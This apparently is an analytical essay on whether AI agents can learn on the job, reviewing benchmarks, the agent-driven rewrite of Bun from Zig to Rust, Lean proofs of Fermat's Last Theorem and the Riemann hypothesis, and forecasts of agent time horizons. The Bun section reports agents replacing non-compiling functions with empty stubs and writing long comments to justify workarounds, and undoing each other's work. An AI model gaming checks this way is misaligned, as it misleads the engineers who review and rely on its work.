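*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often adapt poorly from trial and error, and proposes training them to explore. Results for coding agents are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), further training cut the median number of steps per task from 150 to 98 on one benchmark, and the trained model kept track of requirements that it had previously lost. But those examples come only from tasks that the model newly solved, so they were bound to show improvement.

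The feedback explanation fits the *EnvOS* result well, since showing Opus 5 the right information took it from no successes to ten out of ten. But in *Continual Learning Exam*, telling agents roughly what they had missed and letting them try again added only about five percentage points. Much of the difference is probably due to how precise the feedback was. An agent that sees the new value can copy it, whereas one that learns only which category of requirement it missed still has to find the mistake. Long projects will often lack precise feedback, as with the billing system's month-end tax error.

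Errors in the context window are a plausible cause because the model still reads its old mistakes. They can't explain the decline in SlopCodeBench, where each step starts with an empty window, although errors in the files could. *LongDS-Bench* reset the agent's working environment once, partway through. This helped on tasks where the agent had scored badly without a reset and hurt on tasks where it had scored well. The result would fit with some environments having gone wrong, but chance could produce the same pattern, because an agent that got a low score through bad luck would probably do better in any second run. Repeating the runs without a reset would show how much of the effect comes from the reset.

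*SWE-Residual* (2026) offers a better way to separate inherited errors from other causes. It gives coding agents a predecessor's unfinished work on 111 tasks, many of which have two or three different starting states. Researchers could give the same unfinished code to two agents, only one of which also has the conversation that produced it. If the agent with the conversation did worse, the conversation would be the likely cause. If both did worse than an agent that started from scratch, the likely cause would be the code.

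Frozen weights are the hardest explanation to test. None of the failures above clearly requires weight updates to fix, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly without them. But these runs are short, and frozen weights should matter most when a skill takes more practice than the context window can hold. A fair test would give two copies of an agent the same experience until it overflowed the window, train one copy on that experience each night, and count how often each repeated an earlier mistake. Continual Learning Bench allows systems that update their weights, so researchers could use it to run a version of this test with longer sequences.

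### Do newer models make fewer of these errors?

They probably do, but progress on SlopCodeBench has been slow. On the leaderboard page from Asawa and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol led in late November 2026 with 32.1% of steps solved in isolation, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 31.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 29.6%. Sol solved only one more of the 196 steps than Astra and eight more than GPT-5.5, the best model in the original paper. Anthropic's improvement was larger, from 41 steps with Opus 4.7 to 58 with Opus 5.5.

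Code quality trends differ between companies. Erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. Both companies' models solved somewhat more steps in isolation over those periods, which is another sign that code quality and correctness don't always improve together.

There is less evidence on whether newer models revise their beliefs more readily. Opus 5, a recent model at the time, failed all ten *EnvOS* runs that had no reminder. The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still lists nothing newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Rerunning its forecasting and disease tasks with current models would show whether they still chase the latest score or ignore their own notes.

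## Long projects agents have completed, and forecasts of when on-the-job learning will arrive

Despite these errors, agents with frozen weights finished several projects in 2026 that would have taken people months or years. Two are well documented. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, used agents in May to rewrite it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In August, Anthropic had agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. A third project, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, is more famous, but less is publicly known about how the agents worked.

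| | Bun | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 11 days | About six weeks |
| Agents | Up to 64 at once | Dozens | Unclear |
| What people did | One engineer planned the work, watched the runs and changed their instructions | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities | A mathematician supplied part of the argument |
| Shared record | Two guide files, lists of errors, the code itself | A graph of theorem statements | Unclear |
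| Check | The existing test suite on six platforms | Lean and two independent checkers | Lean and independent checkers |

All three come from Anthropic employees using the company's own models (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025). Companies have little reason to publicise big projects that fail, so these examples show what agents can do at their best, not how often they succeed.

### Rewriting Bun

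Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out from the code how long each piece of data must stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. The agents that translated the code followed both files.

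Sumner ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the fixes. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. When the translated code didn't compile, the agents' next tasks were to fix the roughly 16,000 errors the compiler listed, and then the failing tests. The agents produced 690 million tokens before Sumner merged the new code. Spread evenly over 64 agents, that is nearly 11 million each, about ten times what a million-token context window holds, so the project's state had to be kept in files.

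The workflows also improved as they ran. Two minutes into the full translation, agents started undoing each other's work with version-control commands. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

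This is on-the-job learning in the wider sense, but a person, Sumner, did much of it by noticing what was going wrong and deciding on the lesson. Rewording the instructions worked much better for him than for Patel with his transcripts, probably because each of Sumner's lessons fitted in a sentence or two.

Bun's test suite makes over a million individual checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Every test passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the code, but by July users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one, the translated code for storing file names contained a temporary size of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but none did. The new version could therefore store about 270,000 names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects hit the limit.

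Still, the rewrite works well enough for commercial use. Sumner says Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Mathematicians have been working together on a Lean version since 2024, and expected it to take years. Anthropic's agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean.

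Their early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, each linked to the statements its proof relies on. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next and to find results they can reuse.

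This supports the view that better records can rescue a long project without any change to the weights, although it wasn't a controlled experiment and other changes to the set-up may have helped too. Theorems are also unusually easy to hand over. Once Lean has accepted a proof, another agent can use the result after reading only the statement, without knowing about earlier failed attempts. The billing developer, by contrast, needs to know why two earlier attempts to split up the payments code went wrong.

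Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning during the run. On the third day, one agent told another that a claim in the second agent's planned proof was false. The second agent checked, agreed, and dropped the plan. It revised its beliefs better than the bed-frame forecaster did, which may be because mathematics lets an agent verify a correction at once. The agents were worse at judging how long things would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they aren't a fair sample of how the agents behaved.

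### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, which cites the BBC.

Alpöge did far more than supervise. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a chain of transformations to replace a step that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He may well have provided much of the continuity over those weeks, so the project is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone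 than its fame suggests.

There is strong evidence that the proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers ran the code through their checker within a day and said they had "full confidence" in it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked a shorter version with several tools and found no errors. Mathematicians also have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, which the checker can't do.

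The original proof had around 17 million lines of code, far more than it needed. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter. The agents in SlopCodeBench also wrote bloated code, which might have caused problems in the long run. Lean will accept a clumsy proof, but a company would have to maintain a clumsy billing system for years.

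### What the projects have in common

People could specify the goals of the Bun and Fermat projects almost completely before the work began. The Rust version of Bun had to do what the Zig version did, and the Fermat project's goal fit on one line. Software could check the results, so the agents got prompt, precise feedback, the kind that seems to help them most. Most of the knowledge they needed was public or already written down, such as the rules of Rust, the mathematical literature and Bun's own code.

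The work also split into thousands of parts. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, or roughly four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 files. In METR's sense, the project looks more like 1,448 four-hour tasks, plus the considerable work of making the results fit together, than a single 6,000-hour task. Finishing it therefore doesn't show that an agent has a 6,000-hour time horizon.

The costs support the same conclusion. At Anthropic's list prices, the agents' work on Bun cost around $165,000, compared with $900,000 for 6,000 hours of human work at the $150 an hour METR used. But on the NanoGPT speedrun, people became better value than agents at $3,300 or less. Software can check the results of both projects, but the speedrun, unlike the Bun work, has no finished example to copy.

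Neither project tested whether agents can learn what a particular person wants. Sumner avoided the question by asking for Rust that looked like the old Zig, so the agents could follow his team's existing code on matters of taste. The projects also didn't involve mistakes that take a month to show up, or colleagues who know things nobody has written down. Patel's argument is strongest for work like that. The projects do disprove the cruder claim that agents with frozen weights can't finish anything that would take a person months.

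Companies can probably make more of their work resemble the Bun project by writing specifications and tests first. That would be worthwhile for the billing system's tax calculations but much harder for the lead developer's idea of "simple" code.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

If an agent's horizon is 16 hours and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches L hours is

months = D × log₂(L / 16)

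A month of work is 160 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one takes about 3.3 doublings. That would take about 13 months at one doubling every four months, or about 14 at METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling. At the faster rate, agents would reach six-week projects (240 hours) in 16 months and six months of work (1,000 hours) in 24. Counting from METR's warning in May 2026, a month-long horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027. The best agents may already have passed 16 hours by May 2026, and each doubling they were ahead would bring the date forward by four months.

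The argument about learning implies that this line should bend, at least for real projects. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the calculation has no term for knowledge that an agent can't retain. Here is a simple way to add one. Suppose that on average one lesson every m weeks is both essential to the project and impossible for the agent to keep, and that these lessons turn up at random. The chance of getting through T weeks without meeting one is e^(−T/m). If h is the agent's horizon on self-contained tasks, its chance of finishing a real project is roughly

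P(T) = e^(−T/m) / (1 + T/h)

The second part of the formula is an S-curve like METR's, which passes 50% when T = h. With one such lesson every four weeks (an invented figure), the length at which the agent succeeds half the time grows like this:

| Months from the start | Horizon on self-contained tasks | Horizon on real projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| 13 | 4 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
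| 21 | 16 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 29 | 64 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The agent's horizon on real projects, the length at which it has an even chance of success, never passes m × ln 2, which is about 2.8 weeks here, however capable the agent becomes. Notes that saved half of those lessons would double m and raise the limit to 5.5 weeks. To have an even chance on a six-week project, an agent needs m to be at least 8.7 weeks.

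METR's chart wouldn't show this bend, because its tasks mostly leave out the lessons that cause it. The charted horizon could reach 64 weeks while agents still failed most three-week projects. The important number is m, which nobody seems to have measured and which surely varies a lot between kinds of work. It must have been very long for the Fermat project, since the agents could look up nearly everything they needed in the graph.

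Measurements since May have been inconclusive. METR found in November that agents were weak at judgement, which is roughly what the bent line predicts, but the reason may simply be that judgement is harder to train.

### Dated predictions

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the forecast with the earliest deadline, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. By the end of November, this looked wrong if read strictly. Leading agents still had frozen weights in October, and the gains from experience in Continual Learning Bench were modest. On a looser reading, he could point to how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games and to Claude Fable 5's better use of notes. "Satisfying" is vague enough that he and Patel could disagree about who was right even if they agreed on the evidence.

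Dario Amodei's remark from August 2025 is harder to score because he gave no date. He said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. Transformer reports that the two men's comments led people to wonder whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. Fifteen months after the remark, the company's best public results came from written records and good harnesses, which fits what he said only if those count as continual learning. Amodei was more specific in February 2026, when he told Patel there was a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two. He also thought that AI could have most of its economic effect without continual learning. The Bun rewrite is decent evidence for that claim, at least in software.

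Patel's forecasts are later. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to give current models this ability, but thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had come out only seven years earlier.

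In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That would be between 2030 and 2035, consistent with his earlier estimate. He compared it to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. The first part of the prediction has held up fairly well, if better use of notes counts. Karpathy also expected, in October 2025, that fixing agents' shortcomings would take about a decade.

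Patel's standard is much higher than a six-week project requires. An agent that needed three times as many corrections as a human editor would not meet it, but could still finish the project if the client were willing to give them.
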